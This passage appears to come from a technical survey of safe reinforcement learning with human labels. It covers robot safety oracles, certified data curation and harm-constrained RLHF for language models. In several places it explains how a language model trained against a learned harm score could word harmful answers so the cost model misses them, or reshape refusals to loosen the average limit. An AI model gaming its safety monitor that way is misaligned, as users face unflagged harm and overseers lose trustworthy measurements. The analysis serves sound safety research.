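The methods so far learn about a hazard after the robot has touched it. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) describes SABRE, an algorithm that requests a label before the robot takes an action whose safety is uncertain. Between runs, SABRE can query an oracle, which is a person or other source of labels, about which actions would be safe in any state the robot has already seen.

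SABRE starts with a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate safety functions, each of which marks every state-action pair safe or unsafe. After receiving a set of labels $\mathcal D$, it keeps the candidates that agree with all of them:

$$\mathcal V(\mathcal D)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ f(s,a)=c\ \text{ for every }(s,a,c)\in\mathcal D\}.$$

The robot may follow a policy only if all of the policy's actions are safe under every remaining candidate. It also has one policy the designer knows is safe, such as staying parked.

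Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one metre at a time towards a staircase, and driving forward from the 4-metre mark would send it down the stairs. Every candidate function marks "forward" safe up to some position and unsafe from there on. The robot starts at zero, where the oracle labels "forward" safe, so it can drive to the 1-metre mark. The candidates differ on whether moving forward from there is safe, so SABRE queries the oracle again. This repeats until the robot reaches the 4-metre mark and the oracle answers "unsafe", which shows where the staircase is without the robot falling down it.

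In a larger environment, SABRE rewards the robot for reaching states where the remaining candidates disagree, then requests labels there. It repeats this for as many rounds as there are steps in a run, because each round extends the robot's safety information roughly one step further. It trains the robot for the real task after these rounds are finished.

Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. This holds with certainty, while the guarantee of nearly optimal reward holds with high probability. Ignoring minor factors, reducing the permitted loss of reward from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the bound on the number of labels, while the bound on the number of runs increases at least tenfold.

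On a small test task with four actions and five-step runs, SABRE reached nearly optimal reward over 7,000 runs without taking any unsafe actions. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary agent trained only on reward took many unsafe actions.

The safety proof assumes that the oracle is always right, that the true safety function is one of the candidate functions, and that the designer knows a safe policy. The guarantee of good reward also requires limits on the complexity of the environment and the safety function, and a learning algorithm that can nearly maximize any reward. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on a correct set of candidates a major limitation.

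A single wrong label also breaks the guarantee, because SABRE permanently discards every candidate that disagrees with it, including the true one. If the oracle wrongly labels 4 metres "safe", the robot can drive down the stairs on its next run. If it wrongly labels 2 metres "unsafe", all the remaining candidates have the robot stop there, so SABRE never queries that position again.

Even a small error rate matters when there are many queries. If the oracle wrongly approves 1% of unsafe actions and SABRE queries 300 of them, the chance of at least one wrong approval is $1-0.99^{300}$, or 95%. If three independent reviewers all had to approve each action, the chance would fall to 0.03%, but all three would miss a hazard that the camera angle hid from them. Requiring unanimity also increases false alarms, each of which could permanently close off part of the floor.

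### Inferring constraints at a stated confidence level

Recordings of skilled operators can also provide the trustworthy information. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level, then learns a constraint from demonstrations that is at least as strict as the real one with that level of confidence. Earlier methods either fitted a single constraint or averaged over the plausible ones, and an average may well be too loose.

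For each run, the method estimates a feasibility score, interpreted as the share of people who would judge the run safe. A neural network compares the run with every demonstration, and each comparison adds a fractional count for "feasible" and another for "infeasible". The two totals define a Beta distribution, which describes how uncertain the score is. If the designer wants 90% confidence, the method uses the value that the score exceeds with 90% probability.

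If the counts total 9 for feasible and 1 for infeasible, the Beta distribution has a mean of 0.83, but the program uses a score of 0.69. With ten times as many counts in the same proportion, the mean is 0.89 and the score is 0.85. More demonstrations therefore let the program loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

The designer can also use this constraint to judge whether there are enough demonstrations. They choose a minimum reward, and the program checks whether a policy that obeys the strict constraint can earn it. If the robot needs a reward of 15 but earns only 9 under the constraint learned from 20 demonstrations, the designer collects more and tries again. However, extra demonstrations won't help if the real constraint makes a reward of 15 impossible.

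The confidence level covers uncertainty from limited data. The method assumes that the demonstrators obey the constraint, so if operators regularly drive over a power cable, more recordings would raise the program's confidence that this is allowed. The stated 90% also depends on how well the network's counts represent the evidence.

### Certifying a training set

A random sample of correct labels can support a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the learned model is. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use such a sample to test a set of recorded runs before an agent learns from them. They first train a model on 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips, each labelled to show which clip was safer. The model scores every state, and a run's score is the average over its states. They then keep the highest-scoring runs and train a policy to copy the actions in them (behaviour cloning).

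To decide how many runs to keep, they take 200 runs at random from the whole dataset and label each one according to whether its total cost exceeded the budget. They want at most 25% of the selected runs to be over budget. The program starts with the top 15% of scores, which typically include about 30 of the 200 labelled runs. If $k$ of the $n$ labelled runs in a selection of $N$ are unsafe, it calculates

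$$p=\Pr(X\le k),$$

where $X$ is the number of unsafe runs in a random sample of $n$ from a selection in which just over 25% of the $N$ runs are unsafe. A small $p$ means that such a clean sample would be unlikely if the selection were over the limit, so the selection passes if $p$ is at most 0.1. With 30 labelled runs, it passes if four or fewer are unsafe. Five would give a $p$ of about 0.2.

The program then tests the top 20%, the top 25% and so on. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed. If the top 15% fails, it issues no certificate and instead uses a cautious estimate of how many runs to keep. The chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%. Testing several selections doesn't raise this limit, because the program can certify a bad selection only by wrongly passing the first bad one it tests.

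The limit applies to the whole procedure, so it includes the times when no certificate is issued. A certificate can be much less reliable when the procedure rarely issues one. Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw 2,000 times per model on each task:

| Task | Draws that produced a certificate | Certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | less than 1% |
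| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |

On PointGoal2, every certificate was wrong, but certificates were issued rarely enough to stay within the 10% limit. A designer who kept drawing new samples until one passed would eventually get a certificate there, but would have no reason to trust it.

The number of labels needed for a certificate depends on how clean the best selection is. On PointGoal1, the cleanest selection was 12.7 percentage points below the 25% limit, and 140 labels gave an even chance of a certificate. On CarGoal2, the gap was 3.7 points, and an even chance required 1,064 labels. If every selection is above the limit, the chance of a certificate stays at or below 10%, however many labels are used.

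### What certification achieved

Haroon and Fleming tested the full procedure on 15 tasks. It issued certificates on four, and the cloned policies kept their average cost within budget on 12. Cloning only the runs that were truly within budget also succeeded on 12 tasks, but it needed a label for every run. Three methods that used the recorded cost of every step succeeded on five, four and two tasks.

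Most of this success came from selecting whole runs and copying them. A classifier trained on the 200 labels, without comparisons or a certificate, selected runs well enough to succeed on 11 tasks. The comparisons help by leaving all 200 labels free for the test.

The policies often gave up a lot of reward. On CarGoal1, cloning the entire dataset already met the budget of 25, with a cost of 22.4 and a reward of 15.6. The certified procedure reduced the cost to 7.9 and the reward to 8.5. On a drone task in a second test suite, filtering reduced the cost to zero but cut the reward from 383 to 42, and the procedure did not detect that the drone had almost stopped performing its task.

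Clean training data also doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 58.9, above the budget of 20. The certificate limits the share of unsafe runs in the data, and Haroon and Fleming state that it doesn't limit the policy's cost.

The experiments included errors in the comparisons but not in the 200 labels used for certification. With up to 30% of the comparisons flipped, the selections contained more unsafe runs, but the rate of false certification never exceeded 10%. The comparisons only affect which runs the program selects, and the correct labels still measure how many of those are unsafe. All the labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the experiments don't show what happens when people make mistakes in the certification labels.

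If reviewers miss a fifth of unsafe runs at random, a selection in which 31% of runs are unsafe appears to have only 25%. To keep the real limit at 25%, the designer has to test against a 20% limit. A sample of 30 runs then passes only if at most two are recorded as unsafe, instead of four. Safe runs mislabeled as unsafe make a certificate harder to get but don't weaken its safety guarantee.

### Auditing the final policy

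Once training has finished, the designer can let the robot drive and check what it does. Suppose reviewers examine 300 random runs of the final policy and find no violations. If the true violation rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx1.0\%,$$

so the designer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of runs violate the limit. If the reviewers find one violation, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 470 runs with no more than that one violation. The same calculation works for a language model, with sampled answers in place of runs.

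If the reviewers miss a fifth of violations at random, they detect violations at a rate of $0.8p$, and the bound becomes $1.0\%/0.8\approx1.2\%$. The designer can estimate the miss rate by secretly adding runs with known violations. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the best estimate is 20%, but the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 32%, which would raise the bound to about 1.5%. This method works only if the added violations are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the reviewers never notice contact with the power cable, 300 runs marked clean can't be used to estimate how often the robot crosses it.

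False alarms are easier to handle. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of safe runs, even a perfect robot has only a 5% chance of passing with no flags. But reviewers can re-examine the few flagged runs more carefully, which works as long as they don't dismiss real violations.

A low violation rate is a different requirement from a low average cost. Haroon and Fleming audited their policies across the 15 tasks and put the upper limit on the share of runs over budget at 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for cloning everything. Many of those policies still met the budget on average because their safer runs offset the runs that exceeded it.

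An audit of average cost needs the cost of each run and usually many more runs, because one rare disaster can change the average. If the cost of a 1,000-step run can be anything from 0 to 1,000, the bound that Haroon and Fleming used adds about 71 to the measured average after 100 runs to allow for disasters that haven't appeared. After 2,000 runs, it adds only 3.5. With 2,000 runs of each policy, they could show with 90% confidence per policy that the average cost was within budget for all five seeds on 10 of the 15 tasks.

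The audit has to use runs of the final policy because earlier runs show how a different policy behaved, as in the two-route example. The policy from each training seed also needs its own audit. On PointCircle1, three of Haroon and Fleming's five policies had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two exceeded the budget of 25, with average costs of 27.6 and 59.1. The size and cleanliness of the training data were poor predictors of which policies would fail.

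The designer also has to choose the policy before the audit, to avoid the optimizer's curse. Suppose 20 candidate policies each violate the limit in 1% of runs. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A designer who audits all 20 and picks one with no violations can no longer claim 95% confidence, and has to audit that policy again on new runs. The new runs should start from the conditions the robot will meet in use, and the designer has to repeat the audit after any further training.

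## Limiting harmful output with a learned harm score

No sensor detects harm in a chatbot's answer, so designers who want to limit harmful answers have to train a cost model on people's judgements to score answers for harm. They then train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a set limit.

The starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to make language models helpful. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the predicted reward. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so a run has only one step and the learner doesn't have to predict costs far into the future. Most of the error in the estimated cost comes from the cost model.

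### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a safety constraint to RLHF and believe they were the first to do so. Their annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a complete and well-organized answer wins on helpfulness, but a refusal wins on harmlessness. If annotators had to give a single verdict, they would often weigh the two qualities differently.

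Asking annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately made them more consistent. According to the conference slides for *Safe RLHF*, they agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on a single combined judgement.

An agreement rate of 66.53% is not high, since two annotators who flipped coins would agree half the time. If each annotator independently picks the correct one of two answers with probability $a$, they agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which equals 66.53% when $a$ is about 0.79. On these assumptions, about 21% of the safety judgements are wrong. That error rate could well matter, because in the robot tests PbCRL's learned costs lost their advantage over plain Bradley–Terry scores somewhere between 10% and 30% wrong labels. However, some of the disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion about what counts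 as harm, and in those cases there is no correct answer to recover.

### How the score limits the language model

The cost model learns from the comparisons and the safe/unsafe labels together. For a pair in which annotators judged $y_1$ more harmful than $y_0$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\hat C(y_1)-\hat C(y_0)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1\hat C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_0\hat C(y_0)\big),$$

where $\hat C$ is the harm score, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. The last two terms are the comparison with an imaginary answer at the limit, which PbCRL later used for robots. A positive score therefore means that the cost model expects annotators to call the answer harmful.

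Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a harm score of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier with the same kind of loop that the robot used. They also added a constant to the average, which lowers the limit below zero and is meant to control how often harmful answers occur.

Limiting the average score only loosely controls how often answers are harmful, because the negative scores of very safe answers offset the positive scores of harmful ones. Suppose harmful answers score $+5$ and harmless ones $-3$. The average stays at or below zero as long as no more than 37.5% of answers are harmful. If the language model then learns to word its refusals so that harmless answers score $-5$, up to half of its answers can be harmful. Lowering the limit from zero to $-2$ would reduce these shares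 to 12.5% and 30%, but the permitted share would still rise as harmless answers scored lower.

The mix of prompts matters for the same reason. Dai and colleagues trained on both risky prompts and prompts unrelated to safety. If half the prompts were recipe requests with harmless answers that scored $-3$, an average score of zero would allow harmful answers to 75% of the risky prompts. To limit harm in the answers to risky prompts, a designer has to average over those prompts separately.

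### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave both harmless and harmful answers. In each of three rounds, they generated answers with the current language model, paid people to label them, trained new reward and cost models, and updated the language model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the language model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set.

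These repeated rounds address the problem raised by the two-route example, that training moves the policy to places where nobody has measured the error rate. If the cost model gives a new style of harmful answer a low harm score, the next round's annotators can label it harmful, provided they recognize the harm, and the next cost model can learn from those labels.

Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and more harmless than the original. Dai and colleagues also plotted the scores that a reward model and a cost model gave each version's answers, but this is weaker evidence because training optimizes such scores directly. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of human safety judgements, relies on a similar plot, in which the costs assigned by a fixed cost model moved towards zero harm after training with PPO-Lagrangian. If that model also supplied the training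 cost, as seems likely, the plot shows that the optimization worked, but it would look the same if the language model had learned to write harmful answers that the cost model misses.

### Whether comparisons distort the scores

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons are the wrong way to train a cost model. When annotators compare two harmless answers, they have to mark one as more harmful, and training then raises its score even though nothing is wrong with it. Comparisons also multiply much faster than labels, since $k$ answers to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ possible comparisons but only $k$ safe/unsafe labels. Eight answers, for example, give 28 comparisons and eight labels. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero, and they give an example with only five answers.

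For example, if all scores start at zero, the least harmless of eight safe answers has its score pushed up with a strength of one half by each of its seven comparisons, and down with a strength of one half by its label. If the label counts once, the net push is upward with a strength of 3.

But Dai and colleagues' loss attaches both labels to every comparison, so an answer that appears in seven comparisons has its label counted seven times. At the start, the upward push from the comparisons exactly balances the downward push from the label. As the scores of the other answers fall, the comparisons push less and the label pulls the answer below zero. If training could adjust every score freely, and the comparisons and labels were consistent, no safe answer would rise above zero at any point. The count of 28 comparisons to 8 labels is therefore correct for the number of human judgements, but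 not for their weight in that loss.

Real cost models still score some safe answers as unsafe. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The answer is that it can't be done without a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Dai and colleagues' cost model gave this safe answer a score of 0.80, where any score above zero means unsafe. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to the cost model reacting to alarming words rather than to meaning. That explanation doesn't depend on the argument about comparisons, and a classifier trained on poorly chosen labels could learn to do the same.

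Both errors are false alarms made without high confidence, since a score of 0.80 corresponds to a 69% probability of harm. They would make the language model less willing to discuss locks or explain its refusals. Pandit and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which a harmful answer without the alarming words is scored as safe. This error is worse under a constraint, because training for helpfulness can push the language model's harmful answers towards wording that the cost model misses.

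### A classifier with a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe/unsafe labels. They started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a language model from Meta, retrained its last six layers and added a final layer that outputs a probability of harm. On the lock-picking answer, this classifier gives 0.05 instead of 0.80.

Bounding the score stops very safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, because a very safe answer now adds almost zero to the average. With a budget of 0.05, at most 10% of answers can have a harm probability of 0.5 or more, however safe the rest are.

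The labels also define harm more broadly, counting an answer as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone with malicious intent, whatever the user's stated purpose. A realistic reply to the novelist would therefore count as unsafe. This cost function is misspecified for a designer who wants to allow such replies, even if the classifier reproduces its labels perfectly.

They also replaced the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

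$$\max_{\pi}\;J^R(\pi)-\lambda\max\{0,\;J^C(\pi)-d\}.$$

Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties is weaker here, because a penalty that switches off below the limit can be large without driving the cost to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a penalty coefficient $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ guarantees that the best policy exceeds the budget by at most $\epsilon$, because exceeding it by more would incur a penalty greater than any possible gain in reward.

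With rewards of up to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.01, the penalty would have to be 1,000. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed penalty and don't calculate $R_{\max}$, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the language models they trained. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. They criticize Lagrangian methods for controlling harm only on average, but acknowledge that their own constraint also holds only in expectation, not for each answer.

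The penalty is also sensitive to errors when the estimated cost is near the budget. The full penalty applies to the policy update if the estimate is just above the budget, and none applies if it is just below. A small error in the classifier's average can therefore turn the penalty on or off, much as noise could make CRPO switch between improving reward and reducing cost.

The classifier agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. It scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. These are good results, but the classifier could still be too inaccurate to enforce a strict limit on harmful answers. If it were wrong equally often on harmful and harmless answers, it would flag 8% of the answers from a completely harmless language model. That model could not meet a 5% limit on flagged answers unless it also learned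 to avoid harmless answers that the classifier flags by mistake.

Human evaluators preferred the trained language model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This held for ordinary prompts and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The result is more informative than a lower score from the classifier because people judged the answers directly, but it doesn't measure how often either model gave a harmful answer. Pandit and colleagues changed the labels, the classifier and the penalty together, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

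### A high-confidence test of the average score

A trained language model can have an average harm score just under the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to rule this out. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. The finished language model answers those prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the program calculates an upper bound on the average:

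$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen confidence level. If $U$ is within the limit, the program returns the language model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designer can go back to an earlier model or collect more data.

Suppose the average score is $-0.15$, the standard deviation is 2 and the limit is zero. With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, $U$ is about $-0.05$, so the language model passes. With 200 prompts and the same average, $U$ is about $+0.08$, so the model fails.

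HC-RLHF makes passing the final test more likely by training with a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. Chittepu and colleagues make this margin larger than the one in the final test to allow for the optimizer's curse in repeated measurements on the training prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that their method keeps the chance of returning an unsafe language model below a level the designer chooses. With the t-test, the proof assumes that the average is close to normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. They also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality. They applied the method to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both harmlessness and helpfulness compared with earlier methods.

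In the proof, "unsafe" means that the cost model's average score is above the limit. Suppose that 5% of the answers in the example are harmful, but the cost model misses the harm and scores them $-2$ instead of $+4$. Correct scores would raise the average from $-0.15$ to $+0.15$, so the language model is over the limit even though it passes the test. Testing on 100,000 prompts would not correct this error, because it would only measure the cost model's average more precisely.

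Another problem with HC-RLHF is that its cost model learns only from comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues left out the safe/unsafe terms, which they say artificially inflate the scores of harmful answers and deflate those of harmless ones. But those terms made zero the boundary between harmful and harmless, and comparisons can't determine where zero falls. Subtracting 1 from every score would leave the comparisons unchanged but turn a failing average of 0.5 into a passing −0.5.

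The shift can also differ between prompts. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the data don't directly show whether an answer about explosives is worse than one about insults. The two answers' scores are comparable only as far as the cost model generalizes from one prompt to another. Before relying on the test, a designer would need human reviewers to label answers and show which score separates acceptable answers from harmful ones, and whether that score is the same across topics. With enough labels on held-out answers, the designer could apply the test directly to the labels, and the guarantee would then concern harm as the reviewers judge it.

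Other successors to Safe RLHF change the constraint or how it is applied. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which describes both, balances reward against cost while the language model generates an answer, without changing the model's weights. None of these methods improves the accuracy of the harm judgements it relies on.

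### Correcting noisy harm labels

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to correct the labels themselves. They assume that most labels are noisy but that experts have checked a few. They also let the miss rate and false-alarm rate vary between answers, since annotators disagree more often about borderline violations than about blatant ones.

One network estimates the two error rates for each answer. The program uses these rates to correct the noisy labels, then matches the corrected examples with expert-checked examples that have similar text. It adjusts the estimated rates until the two sets agree as closely as possible. A second network then learns to score answers, using a training loss with the same kind of correction used for the robot's sensor.

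For example, suppose annotators marked 30% of a group of medical answers harmful, while experts marked 50% of similar answers harmful. The difference could come from a miss rate of 40% with no false alarms, or from a miss rate of 50% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both explanations give the same corrected average for this group, but they would give different averages if the language model's medical answers became safer. Pan and colleagues' proof that the method finds the right rates assumes that the matching can separate truly harmful answers from truly harmless ones.

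They tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 dialogues with harm labels. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. A network trained on clean data determined which labels were most likely to flip, so the errors were concentrated in particular answers, whereas the flips in the TraCeS test were independent. Without correction, the scores explained 65% of the variation in the clean test labels. They explained 80% with CleanRM, but only 69% when the correction used a single error rate for all answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the error rate vary between answers. In a separate test with 20% of labels flipped, the scores still explained more than 80% of the variation when the clean labels made up only about 1% of the data.

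Pan and colleagues then used the learned scores to train two language models and tested them on three sets of adversarial prompts. HarmBench supplied 2,000 jailbreak attempts, FFT contains prompts meant to provoke toxic language, and DAN consists of jailbreaks that users posted online. The table gives the share of answers that a separate language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, classified as safe. TrainRef performed best among the other correction methods in this test.

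| Language model | Test | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

The improvement is consistent, and the judge was not the network that supplied the training signal. On HarmBench, correction reduced Qwen3-8B's unsafe answers from 33.5% to 20.6%. But the comparison doesn't include a language model trained on entirely clean labels, so it doesn't show how much of the damage from label noise the method repaired. The judge also counted any refusal as safe, and these tests didn't measure helpfulness, so a language model that refused every request would have received a perfect score of 1.

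This is only indirect evidence about constrained learning. CleanRM corrects a reward model, and the language models were trained to raise its score without any limit on harm. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each score with its group's average, so a constant error in the scores cancels out. Under a harm budget, the same error could make a harmful policy pass or a harmless one fail. The experiment shows that better labels can help the language model learn to prefer better answers. Pan and colleagues didn't test whether the corrected average would be accurate enough to compare with a limit.

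### Asking people throughout training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask people to judge the language model's answers throughout training instead of using a cost model. Their method aims to keep every version of the language model within the limit, including the slightly altered versions it tries. Each judgement is a single bit, which either labels one answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable" or chooses between two answers.

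In place of a multiplier, the method uses a barrier. If $h(\pi)$ is the policy's safety margin, meaning how far its average harmlessness is above the required minimum, the method maximizes

$$J^R(\pi)+\eta\log h(\pi)$$

for a small constant $\eta$. The weight on safety is $\eta/h$, so it grows tenfold when the margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. The method also subtracts a confidence allowance from its estimate of the margin and limits each update so that the margin can't shrink by more than half.

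To estimate the margin, the method shows each answer to many evaluators and records the share $p$ who find it acceptable. With the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, the answer's margin is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1 if 73% of evaluators approve and zero if half do. The method then averages these margins over many answers.

The conversion requires a known curve that links an answer's true margin to the chance of approval. The curve need not be logistic, but approval must become more likely as the margin rises, and the same curve must apply to every answer. People can make mistakes, as long as the chance of a mistake follows the curve. With a logistic curve, mistakes are common near the limit and rare far from it.

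Suppose instead that 10% of "unacceptable" verdicts are recorded as "acceptable" because evaluators are tired or click the wrong button. If four mildly acceptable answers each have a margin of 0.6 and one very harmful answer has a margin of $-3$, the true average is $-0.12$, which violates the limit. The mistaken approvals raise the apparent margins to about 0.76 for the acceptable answers and $-1.79$ for the harmful one, so the estimated average is $+0.25$.

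A designer who knew about the 10% could build it into the curve, and the proof would still hold. But no single curve can describe errors that depend on the topic. If 80% of evaluators approve of a confident but dangerous medical answer because they don't know the facts, the method gives it a margin of 1.39.

Under its assumptions, the method keeps every policy it tries within the limit with high probability, as long as training starts from a policy the designer knows is safe. The main obstacle is the number of judgements it needs. The leading term in the bound on that number grows as $1/\epsilon^8$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies that term by 256.

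Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with only eight adjustable parameters. Each of 300 rounds used 1,024 answers and 256 simulated evaluators per answer, or about 79 million acceptability judgements in total, not counting the comparisons. Across three training runs, the smallest estimated margin was $+0.025$, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A method with Lagrange multipliers reached a helpfulness of 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies during training were over the limit, the worst with a margin of $-0.51$.

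Chen and colleagues simulated the evaluators by converting scores from Dai and colleagues' Beaver-7B cost model into random votes, using the logistic curve that the method assumes. They used the same scores to measure whether each policy was safe. The experiment therefore assumes that people's errors follow this curve and that the cost model is always right about harm. If Beaver-7B gave a dangerous answer a safe score, most of the simulated evaluators would approve it during training, and the final measurement would count it as safe too.
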